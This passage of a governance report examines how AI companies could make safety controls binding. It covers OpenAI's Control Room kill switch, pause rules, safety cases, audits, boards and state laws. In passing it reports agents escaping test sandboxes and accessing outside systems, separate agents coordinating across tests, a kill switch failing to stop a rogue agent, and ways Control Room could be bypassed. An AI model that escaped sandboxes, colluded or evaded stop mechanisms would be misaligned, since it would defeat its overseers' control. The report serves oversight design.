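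Congress tried to fix this in December 2020 by prohibiting managers from interfering with the representatives. In February 2024 an expert panel told the FAA that Boeing's reorganisation had made interference and retaliation harder. But managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and furloughs, so the representatives were still not fully independent of the people whose work they checked.

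### Columbia and the foam that always came off

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up when it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA's design requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off in more than 80% of the missions with usable pictures. Because the shuttle had always returned safely despite this, managers came to see the foam as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually accept a breach of their own standard because nothing terrible has followed.

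Safe landings after foam loss were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each loss of foam had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle, NASA would still have had a 55% chance of getting through 60 of them without a disaster.

The schedule made it harder for NASA managers to take the foam seriously. NASA had promised to finish the core of the American part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. When a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers did not classify the strike as an anomaly that they had to resolve before flying again. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

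The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA gave this role to its chief engineer but soon replaced it with a broader system. Engineering, safety and medical officials can now take an objection up their own chains of command, and the head of NASA makes the final decision.

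In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off its tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that waiting would crowd later flights into less time and that the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials accepted his decision partly because the crew would have that shelter. Discovery returned safely, but that is weak evidence that he was right.

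This was an override, but the objection was handled much better than those of the Columbia engineers or Google's Bard reviewers. The person making the decision heard the objection, answered it and took responsibility in public. NASA had built a reliable way for bad news to reach its leaders, but had not created the independent veto over waivers that the board wanted.

### How much of this applies to AI companies?

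The findings about people probably carry over best. A tester at an AI company has much the same reasons to meet a deadline as a drug reviewer does, and to avoid annoying a manager as a Boeing representative does. The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over. One disputed study found roughly three times as many serious problems after rushed drug reviews, but that doesn't justify expecting the same increase from rushed AI releases.

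Measuring the effect directly would take a long time. Suppose rushed AI releases had a 15% chance of a serious problem and unrushed ones had a 5% chance. Researchers would need roughly 140 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard. The leading developers don't make nearly that many major releases in a year, and some of the harms that worry people most have never happened.

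The Gujarat experiment depended on a legal limit and on a measurement that a second engineer could repeat. Tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities are less settled. Two honest teams using different tools can get different results, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either had cheated. But some AI controls can be checked more like chimney emissions. An inspector can check whether a sandbox connects to the internet, or whether the scoring software can see a model's private reasoning. Anthropic had failures of both kinds in 2026, and unannounced spot checks would work well for these controls.

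Normalisation of deviance may be a greater danger in AI than it was at NASA. The shuttle stayed much the same between flights, but each new AI model may be able to do things the last one could not, so an old model's harmless escape is poor evidence that a new model's escape would be harmless. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the suspicious scanning of June 2026 to a hacking evaluation, and this familiar explanation may have made the scanning seem acceptable even though the sandbox was no safer.

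Unlike NASA, AI companies can often undo a mistake. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, but NASA could not have recalled Columbia after launch. A rushed test therefore matters less for a chatbot that the company can switch off than for a model whose weights anyone can download, or for an agent that is already inside someone else's computers.

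## Which internal arrangements could make a safety control binding?

A safety control is binding when ignoring it takes more effort than following it. In most of the failures so far, ignoring the control was easier. OpenAI's on-call staff could let a suspicious hacking test continue in June 2026 by doing nothing, and Google's reviewers would have had to win an argument to delay Bard. To make a control binding, a company can change what happens when nobody acts, give someone outside the launch team the power to act, or make a warning harder to ignore.

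### Stopping by default

Under a stop-by-default rule, work cannot start or restart until a named person clears it, so a missing test or a slow reviewer holds up the launch. This mainly keeps teams from skipping the review, since they cannot go ahead without clearance. It also helps when warnings go unanswered, because a team cannot treat the lack of a reply as permission.

Anthropic used this rule during its April 2026 freeze, when every repaired training environment had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run. Staff reassigned to security work that spring also had to meet strict exit criteria before they returned to their old projects, and most teams had done so by early summer. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then restarted most of its reinforcement learning but kept some high-risk environments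 off until a person had reviewed them.

OpenAI held back much of its Astra work in the same way until each workload met new security requirements. It moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first, which makes sense because a freeze that also stops safety research can itself do harm.

In November, OpenAI described how it had built the rule into software. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), a researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it, and the job sends this number with each request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room and rejects the request if someone has stopped the job. If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request, a design engineers call "fail-closed".

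OpenAI put the kill switch in the inference engines because research code is spread across many teams and changes often. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of a stopped job may keep running, but it can't get anything more from the model through the controlled system.

The obvious way to avoid Control Room is to run a model outside it. OpenAI continually looks for models running this way, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The fail-closed design could also create pressure for a bypass, because a fault in Control Room or an attack on it could halt research across the company. Managers who lost a day's work that way might ask for an emergency switch, and whoever controlled that switch could then undo the protection.

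A stop mechanism also has to work when someone uses it. David Robinson, who used to lead OpenAI's safety reports, cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room, no count of the jobs it has stopped and no figures on false alarms.

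### Giving the person on call the power to stop

An on-call engineer is often the first person to learn that something is wrong, and usually one of the most junior people who could act on it. Giving her the authority to enforce a control helps most when warnings would otherwise go unanswered. It also makes the control harder to override, because a manager has to restart something she has already stopped.

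Under OpenAI's August rule, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the rule had applied on 19 July, responders would have had to begin stopping the tests about five hours sooner.

The new rule might have done less on 27 June, when responders correctly traced the network scanning to a hacking test. The alert was real, because models were scanning the network, so a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. But a tired engineer could treat any alert with a known cause as false. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring responders to show that the activity was permitted, as well as where it came from.

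The half-hour limit also applies only when the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. So whoever decides which boundaries are critical and how confident the system must be controls how often anyone has to stop. A research manager who found the pauses annoying could have those settings changed while the rule stayed the same.

Software can enforce a safety control before a person responds. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it had paged did not respond. Anthropic has gone further for its internal hacking tests. If its monitor detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person, who only has to decide whether to restart the task.

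Someone also needs to be responsible for that restart decision. Restarting is more tempting than continuing, because by then the team has lost time and usually believes it has fixed the fault. OpenAI's promised decision rights include approving a restart, but the company has not published who will hold that right. The best candidate would be someone who understands the model's behaviour and isn't waiting for the test results.

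### A written argument before training

Safety cases put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as a way to justify deploying a system. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, to reinforcement learning runs on its most advanced models, and published guidelines for this on 28 September 2026.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account. The training team first writes a case that covers three layers of protection: how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitoring would catch what gets through. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. Finally, several senior leaders review the case, including the head or a vice-president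 of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

The dissent report is a good safeguard against what happened with Google's Bard, where the reviewers' manager removed their recommendation to block the release. An objection that must reach the decision-makers in writing, with a reply attached, is much harder to remove. With the vetoes, a majority of colleagues can't override a reviewer who says no.

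Vetoes work better when reviewers judge independently. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of three reviewers would spot 60% of dangerous runs and wrongly block 5% of safe ones. If they judge independently, only 0.4³ = 6.4% of dangerous runs get past all three, though they also block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of safe runs. If all three rely on the same briefing and make the same mistakes, they are no better than one reviewer, and 40% of dangerous runs get through.

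OpenAI's reviewers would not be fully independent. At least two of them help run its research, so they have a stake in the results, and the head of safety may be the only one willing to say no. It is also unclear whether the chief executive could overrule a veto.

Under a useful rule in the guidelines, if someone finds a problem after approval that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately begin a plan to pause every run that relies on that case. A similar rule for evaluations would have changed the events of July. The break-in that responders found on 5 July would have undermined any safety case for tests that used the same service. Someone would have had to write a new safety case before the restart on 7 July, which would have given a dissenter a reason to ask what the agents had been doing on the service, though the leaders might still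 not have heard about the message board.

The September guidelines would not have applied to those tests because they cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. Control Room has since widened the requirement, so researchers must now link every job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations, to an approved safety case.

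A team in a hurry could write a weak safety case, or run a new experiment under a case written for a safer one. The second would be a bypass that is hard to notice, because the records would show an approved case. OpenAI treats rigorous safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that it can match those in aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of AI capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. thezvi quotes its plan for outside assessors to examine training safeguards alongside OpenAI's own safety cases, which could expose some of the weak ones.

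### How much of this OpenAI has implemented

OpenAI's remedies range from working software to promises. The table gives their status in late 2026, based on the company's statements and press reports of them.

| Remedy | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Pause if staff cannot rule out an alert within 30 minutes | In use since August |
| Responders may end an experiment | In use since August |
| Central system that stops model output | Deployed across research infrastructure by November |
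| Refuse all requests if that system fails | In use for frontier research in November, due for other research within days |
| Approved safety case for each agentic research job | Required by November |
| Automatic pause if nobody answers an alert | In development in August, and still being introduced in late September |
| Dissent reports and senior vetoes | Still being introduced in late September |
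| Safety in senior leaders' performance reviews | Still being introduced in late September |
| Defined decision rights for incidents | Promised in August, not published |

OpenAI's software is further along than its changes to who makes decisions. This may be partly because software is easier to announce, and OpenAI may have settled some of the decision rights privately. But the unpublished decision rights matter most when people disagree. Control Room can carry out a stop order in 35 seconds, but OpenAI still has to specify who may give that order over a senior executive's objection and who may reverse it.

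### An alert two days before launch

A hypothetical case shows how much the design of these arrangements matters. A developer plans to launch a model at noon on Thursday. At noon on Tuesday, its monitoring system reports that, during a final test, the model used a password it had found to access a system outside the sandbox. Perhaps someone set up the test badly and the model did what it was allowed to do, or perhaps it knowingly broke a restriction and will do the same on customers' computers. The investigation will take until noon on Sunday.

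| Time | With an advisory committee | With a stop by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, 12:00 | The on-call engineer asks the product head whether to pause the test | The on-call engineer has 30 minutes to show that the alert is false |
| Tuesday, 12:30 | The product head lets the test continue | The engineer can't show it, so she pauses the test, which suspends the launch clearance |
| Tuesday, 18:00 | The safety head decides to call the committee | The safety head decides what evidence a new clearance will need |
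| Wednesday, 12:00 | The committee votes to recommend a three-day delay | The product head applies for clearance, and a colleague from another team writes a dissent report |
| Wednesday, 20:00 | The chief executive hears both sides and decides to sleep on it | The safety head vetoes clearance until the investigation ends |
| Thursday, 09:00 | The chief executive decides to launch with extra monitoring | The chief executive could sign a waiver and send it to the board's safety committee, but decides against it |
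| Thursday, 12:00 | The model launches | The model stays unreleased |
| Sunday, 12:00 | Investigators report on a model that customers are already using | Investigators report, and the reviewers clear the model or order a fix |

At the first company, the committee does its job and the chief executive listens to it. But the product head, who is responsible for the deadline, makes the first decision, and the launch proceeds if others hesitate. If the chief executive had been on a long flight on Thursday morning, the first company would still have released the model, whereas the second would have delayed it.

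The delay could still be a mistake. At $15 million a week, as in the earlier release example, a three-day delay costs about $6.4 million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has the fault, and that launching with it would cause $200 million of harm. Waiting then avoids $20 million of expected harm and is clearly worth it. But if the company would bear only a quarter of the harm, waiting saves it an expected $5 million, less than the delay costs, so the advisory committee loses the argument even though it is right.

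If the chance of a real fault is only 2%, waiting avoids an expected $4 million of harm and costs $6.4 million. Under the stop-by-default design, the company waits anyway. The break-even point is about 3.2%, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely in an afternoon. A company that chooses this design accepts some unnecessary delays in exchange for fewer launches that it should have stopped.

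### False alarms

Most alerts will probably be false, even with a very good monitor, because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs a day and one of them is dangerous. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless jobs, staff will get about ten false alerts for every real one. Suppose they can dismiss eight of the false alerts within half an hour, but the other two each stop work for four hours. If idle computers and staff cost $10,000 an hour, those two stoppages cost $80,000 a day, or about $29 million a year.

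A large developer could afford the expense of false alarms, but the more serious problem is probably that staff get used to dismissing alerts. Someone who has seen ten false alarms in a row expects the eleventh to be false too, and the researchers whose job she has stopped will welcome that conclusion. Anthropic's reviewers made this mistake in the spring with warnings about some training environments. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning and working with the people who build the environments to make the warnings more precise.

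Staff are more willing to order a pause when it interrupts less work, so companies could make pauses narrow. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task, so that staff can stop one suspicious experiment without stopping the others. Narrow pauses would have been risky in July, though, because agents in separate tests were working together and stopping one would have left the others running.

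### Reporting lines, budgets and internal audit

A manager responsible for a launch date can block a safety reviewer's promotion without mentioning safety. An independent reporting line lets someone else decide her pay and career progress, ideally a person who answers to the board. This helps prevent managers from overriding her or softening bad news before it reaches senior leaders. Banks with powerful risk officers had a lower risk of extreme losses before and after the 2008 crisis, though cautious banks may simply have been more likely to appoint such officers.

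A company spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI put all its safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group in 2025 and that the group's leader serves a one-year term (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). OpenAI said the rotation balances continuity with fresh perspectives, and it may also stop one person from holding too much power. But a leader who expects to need a new job at the company within a year has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives whose launches she reviews. A longer term or a guaranteed next post would make her more independent.

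Companies can weaken a safety team less visibly by leaving its duties in place but denying it the computing power to carry them out. A protected budget prevents this. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team but broke the promise, and the flaw in the design was that the team had to request its share from the people who wanted to use it for something else. The company's new monitoring avoids this problem because it is compulsory for training and testing the strongest models with tools, so the safety budget grows automatically with the work. Executives could still cut this budget by monitoring fewer jobs, but they would have to change a published requirement.

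Many banks combine these ideas in a system called the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the researchers and product teams, who build the models and are responsible for the risks they create. The second is the specialists in safety, security and legal compliance, who set standards and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, a team independent of management that checks the other two and reports to the board. Schuett argues that the system can expose risks that everyone assumes someone else is handling.

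Anthropic's accidental training on its models' private reasoning seems to have come from this kind of gap. A second-line team could have been responsible for the missing check, and an internal auditor could have found the larger error with a random spot check.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett adds that internal auditors could give the board a more accurate view of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He concedes that there is little empirical evidence for these benefits, that audit slows a company down, and that it depends on people who are able and willing to find fault. Having three lines of defense can also create confusion. The June alert passed between specialists, and another layer of specialists would not have helped unless someone was in charge of the whole problem.

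Internal auditors can report a problem without being able to stop anything. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider what should happen when a company fails a compliance review. It could carry on as before, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. They recommend the middle option for more ambitious companies, and even their most comprehensive approach doesn't require full compliance first. That seems right, because a company that had to halt a launch over a missing signature would soon start writing vaguer rules. But the company needs to decide which areas are key before the audit, when nobody knows which launch that decision will delay.

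### Boards that can halt a release

A board committee, unlike an employee, can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the Safety and Security Committee "oversight" of management's safety decisions, but the committee's strongest power comes from the terms on which the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. Under those terms, the business became a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public mission against profit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The terms also let the committee require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own thresholds.

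The terms are also meant to keep the committee separate from the business. Its chair can observe the company's board but not sit on it, and the company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. But when the terms took effect, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. If management ignored an order to halt, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, but many of the same people would have to act against themselves.

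The power to halt one release is still an improvement on what the board had in 2023, when directors who distrusted Altman could either put up with him or fire him. A committee that can postpone a single model for a month has a much less drastic option, so its threat to act is more believable. No public case shows the committee using this power against management's wishes.

The committee still depends on management for information, so it is unlikely to learn of an alert raised two days before a launch unless someone has a duty to report it. OpenAI's September guidelines would help, because they let the committee see safety cases and give auditors enough access to check them. A company could add a simple rule that any veto, or any executive decision to overrule one, must be reported to the committee within hours, and that the model stays unreleased until the committee replies.

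### Anthropic's officer, Trust and shareholders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can act faster than any board, but needs protection in a dispute with the chief executive. A sensible rule would delay a release if the two disagree and require the board to decide within a fixed number of days. The board would also have to approve any dismissal of the officer.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a more powerful but slower remedy. Anthropic designed the Trust so that its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, could choose a majority of the board. If the chief executive kept ignoring safety objections, the trustees could choose directors willing to replace him. That would take weeks or months, so it can discourage repeated bad decisions but is of little use for stopping an imminent launch.

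When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, its terms let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This makes some sense as protection against trustees who become incompetent or unreasonable. But it also means that shareholders, who would lose the most money from a long pause, could weaken the body that might insist on one.

If the supermajority rule still applies after Anthropic's recent stock listing, its effect depends on who now holds the votes. Founders and early investors who chose the company partly for its mission may vote differently from pension funds and hedge funds that bought shares last month. But scattered shareholders find it harder to organise, so a supermajority may be harder to assemble than when a few large investors held most of the stock.

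Listed companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors about important facts, which gives Anthropic a stronger reason to make its safety claims accurate. Its lawyers may respond by making the claims vaguer. Staff can also see in the daily share price how investors react to caution. Shares reportedly rose after the company delayed its next model in November, but a longer pause could lower the price, and staff who own shares would lose money. A safety officer with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if her veto cut the price by 10%. Anthropic could reduce this conflict of interest by paying veto holders mostly in cash or making them sell their shares on a fixed schedule.

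### Paying people for safety

The same problem applies to the executives who run training and launches. OpenAI's September guidelines would hold the senior leaders in charge of a training run responsible for its safety case and the response to any incident, and would count both in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Microsoft went further on cybersecurity, announcing in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards security goals.

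Tying leaders' pay to the quality of a test can give them less reason to cut it short. But rewarding them for having few incidents gives them a reason to discourage reports, and rewarding fast responses to alerts encourages quick dismissals. It would be safer to judge them on things a second person can check, such as whether the team answered every point in the dissent report and whether a surprise drill stopped the right jobs.

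The size of a safety bonus matters too. If a successful launch adds $1 million to the value of an executive's shares, a $50,000 safety bonus is unlikely to change many decisions. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that reducing the reward for speed may work better than adding a small one for care. Some of the harm may appear years after the bonus is paid. European rules make banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years. An AI company could do the same and cancel the unpaid part if a leader turned out to have hidden a known danger.

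### Protecting people who speak up

A protected reporting channel lets staff raise a concern without going through the manager who might have caused it. It is meant to keep warnings from going unanswered. Anthropic and OpenAI both have one. The channel works only if staff believe that it will protect them and that someone will act on their report.

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang has probably weakened employees' belief that they can raise safety concerns without being punished. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that all three had recently voiced alarm about AI in public and believe they were fired for their safety advocacy. OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns and says the researchers' misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. thezvi expects a chilling effect whoever is right, which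 seems likely because colleagues can't see the evidence and may decide it is safer to stay silent.

The case also shows that these channels protect an employee who tells the right person inside the company, but if she believes that person has ignored her, she may go to an outsider, where she has much less protection. Companies could give employees less reason to do this by treating their warnings like automated alerts, with a named owner, a deadline for a reply and an automatic copy to a board member if the deadline passes. OpenAI's planned escalation protocol covers problems that employees spot as well as automated alerts, but its 30-minute rule applies only to alerts from the monitoring system.

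Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the company would also publish regular internal updates while investigating a serious incident, and employees could apply to see the original transcripts. If this had been normal practice in May 2026, the team that noticed the message board might have found colleagues who had seen the same thing.

### Writing down every exception

All these controls will sometimes need exceptions. A register of waivers records each exception, including the rule it waives, who requested it, who approved it, the reason, any extra safeguards and its end date. If the exception isn't renewed by that date, the original rule applies again. A register helps against compression and repeated overrides because it lets people see together decisions that can each look reasonable alone.

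If a company grants 12 waivers in a year and each adds a 2% chance of a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident is roughly 22% (1 − 0.98¹²), even though each waiver might seem worth approving on its own. A board that saw the full list could notice this, and see whether the waivers clustered around launches or came from one executive. NASA's managers might have found it harder to treat falling foam as routine if someone had had to sign the same exception before each flight.

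No leading AI company is known to keep a general register of this kind. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly when it loosens its requirements in response to a rival, which covers one type of exception. A fuller register would take little extra work, because a company already has to make these decisions and would only need to write them down.

The easiest way to get around a register of waivers is to avoid calling an exception a waiver. A manager can decide that a shortened test counts as the full test, or that a new model is a minor update that doesn't need testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could interpret an unclear rule generously, which could have the same effect as a waiver without ever appearing on the register. The register would have to include interpretations too, and an auditor would need to compare it with a sample of launches to find the exceptions that nobody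 recorded.

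## Can auditors, regulators or agreements between companies enforce internal controls?

Outsiders can enforce a company's controls only if they can find out what happened inside the company and penalize it for ignoring them. By December 2026, outside evaluators had better access than before, and California had taken OpenAI to court. But no evaluator had the power to stop a release, and no developer was known to have paid a fine under a law written for frontier AI.

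### What a reviewer would need to see

A compliance review depends on the information available to the reviewer, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four kinds. Each kind can reveal different failures, as the cases already described show. Published policies and organisation charts would reveal a control that has no owner, but not one that staff skip. Internal reports could show a missing approval, such as the one for Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India. Staff interviews could reveal a rushed schedule like GPT-4o's. A reviewer would have needed access to the code or the training records to discover that Anthropic's scoring software was reading its models' private reasoning.

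In the cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads only the first kind of information, and the company then announces that a review took place. Such a review would probably have missed those three failures. In the most thorough review, accountants and technical experts use all four kinds and repeat the review every 12 months.

Reviewers also need rules specific enough that they can tell when a company breaks them. They can easily check a rule like "The head of evaluations signs a complete test report before the release date", whereas "We test our models thoroughly before major releases" is almost impossible to break. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning the whole policy into a list of checkable rules, which would also show a company's board how much of the policy is too vague to check.

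Outside reviews would probably improve compliance, partly because employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer things they have not told senior management. Reviews could also reassure competitors. For example, proof that a rival had kept its safeguards would stop OpenAI from using its clause about rivals to loosen OpenAI's own safeguards.

The main drawback of outside review is probably the security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year across all those companies and every kind of supplier, so it is little help in judging how risky a careful reviewer would be. Staff may also write less down if they expect an outsider to read it, which would make the next review worse.

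### How much an audit can prove

Because a company can fully comply with a bad policy, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge whether its practices are good enough, as well as whether it keeps its promises. They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

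Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A company determined to fool its auditors could therefore probably do so. This is less of a problem because most of the failures of 2026 seem to have come from neglect. An auditor who asked Anthropic for proof that its test environments were offline would have had a good chance of finding the error, even without being able to detect deception.

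The timing of audits is harder to fix. OpenAI took two days to restart its cybersecurity tests after the break-in of 5 July, and an annual audit would have come months too late. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding should state its assumptions and expire when one of them fails. Under that rule, any earlier finding that the sandbox was secure would have expired after the break-in, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to tell the auditor about it.

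Neither paper measures whether audits make AI companies safer. Some contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the answer. The best evidence that auditors can change behaviour is still the Gujarat experiment, in which factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

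The freedom to choose an auditor can spoil an audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a company deserves to fail, and each of five auditors has a 30% chance of passing it because their methods differ. An auditor assigned at random passes it 30% of the time. If the company can sound out all five and hire the most lenient, the chance that it finds one willing to pass it is

1 − 0.7⁵,

or about 83%. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between a company and its auditor. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

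Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator shows why people worry about evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who hold Anthropic shares. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but the managers who run the joint business would not want a damning report.

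Nonprofit evaluators can avoid taking a fee from the company they evaluate. METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. But these groups still need access, which the company can refuse to renew. An evaluator that exists to study frontier models may fear losing that access more than an accounting firm fears losing a client.

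### What became of the September promises

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

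| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Its findings, without approval but subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redactions |
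| Transluce, a research organisation | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Independent findings for the public |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | OpenAI | Training runs | Some lessons, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to the promise. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

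METR cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged material. Excluding privileged material could hide the kind of dispute that a compliance review should examine. When executives argue about whether a rule applies, they often ask a lawyer, as Mira Murati did when she checked Altman's claim about GPT-4 Turbo. If Anthropic's executives had a similar argument, the decisive messages might be privileged.

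OpenAI's first arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has a six-week pilot, which its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as on-site. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate test of its monitoring. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable.

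thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge, and he is right about that. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. An accord that leaves each company to negotiate the details with its own auditor is much easier to satisfy.

One of the better terms of Apollo's pilot with OpenAI is that Apollo can publicly describe the limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the pilot. If OpenAI withholds a file, Apollo can at least tell readers that it could not check something. This gives OpenAI a reason to share more, provided that customers, journalists or regulators pay attention.

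Evaluators put pressure on companies mainly by publishing their findings, but a report that takes four months to prepare cannot affect a launch planned for next week. Evaluators will have more influence if a regulator can act on what they find.

### What the laws make enforceable

California's SB 53, the first American state law of its kind, makes what was a voluntary safety policy a legal duty. It requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has the same basic design. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage serious risks, and following its code of practice is a recognised way to comply.

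| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to follow own policy | Yes | Yes | Yes for companies that sign the code; others must show they manage the risks another way |
| Internal use of models | The policy must cover it, and the state receives regular risk summaries | Similar to California | Limited, because the duties attach to models on the EU market |
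| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks, and requires an anonymous channel | No special protection, so staff rely on the state's general law | EU whistleblower rules, plus a promise in the code not to retaliate |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
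| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier AI, in SB 315. Each additional state law gives companies another reason to ask for a single national law.

All of these laws let the company write many of its own rules. In California, a developer breaks the law if it bypasses a required test or lies about having done it. But if the developer's policy gives executives the final say, they can legally override the requirement. The developer can also amend the policy, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law may therefore encourage companies to write policies so permissive that they are hard to break.

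An early dispute arose from vague wording in a company's safety framework. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with "High" hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. An outside reviewer who had turned the policy into a checklist would probably have found the ambiguity before the launch.

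The European Commission has the strongest remedy, which is to order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. That power would be less useful against an experiment inside a company. The research prototype that did most of the damage to Hugging Face may well fall outside the EU AI Act, because it was never for sale.

### How the Hugging Face breach slipped past SB 53

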